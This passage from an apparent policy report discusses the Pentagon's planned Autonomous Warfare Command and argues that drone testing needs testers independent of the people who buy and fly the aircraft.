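On 30 September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts together. A memo of 30 November schedules its first operations for 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team building the command was to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate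 existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws.

A single command could improve the evidence by making every service record failures in the same way and by pooling flight hours now kept in separate logs. But the memo describes the command's mission as building uncrewed forces rapidly and cheaply, and that description doesn't mention testing. If the same organisation buys the drones, sends them out and judges whether they work, its staff have little reason to report problems.

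An American military drone is now checked mainly by the programme's own testers, the armed service's operational test agency and, for the largest programmes, the reduced central office. Congress and its auditors usually get involved later. For the V-BAT, the Coast Guard's research centre ran the tests instead of the maker. That arrangement is a reasonable minimum for the patrol drone, although the centre belongs to the service that wanted the aircraft. The person who signs the permission should also receive the testers' raw logs and any dissenting opinions, and the testers should be able to refuse approval without the agreement of the people who want to fly.
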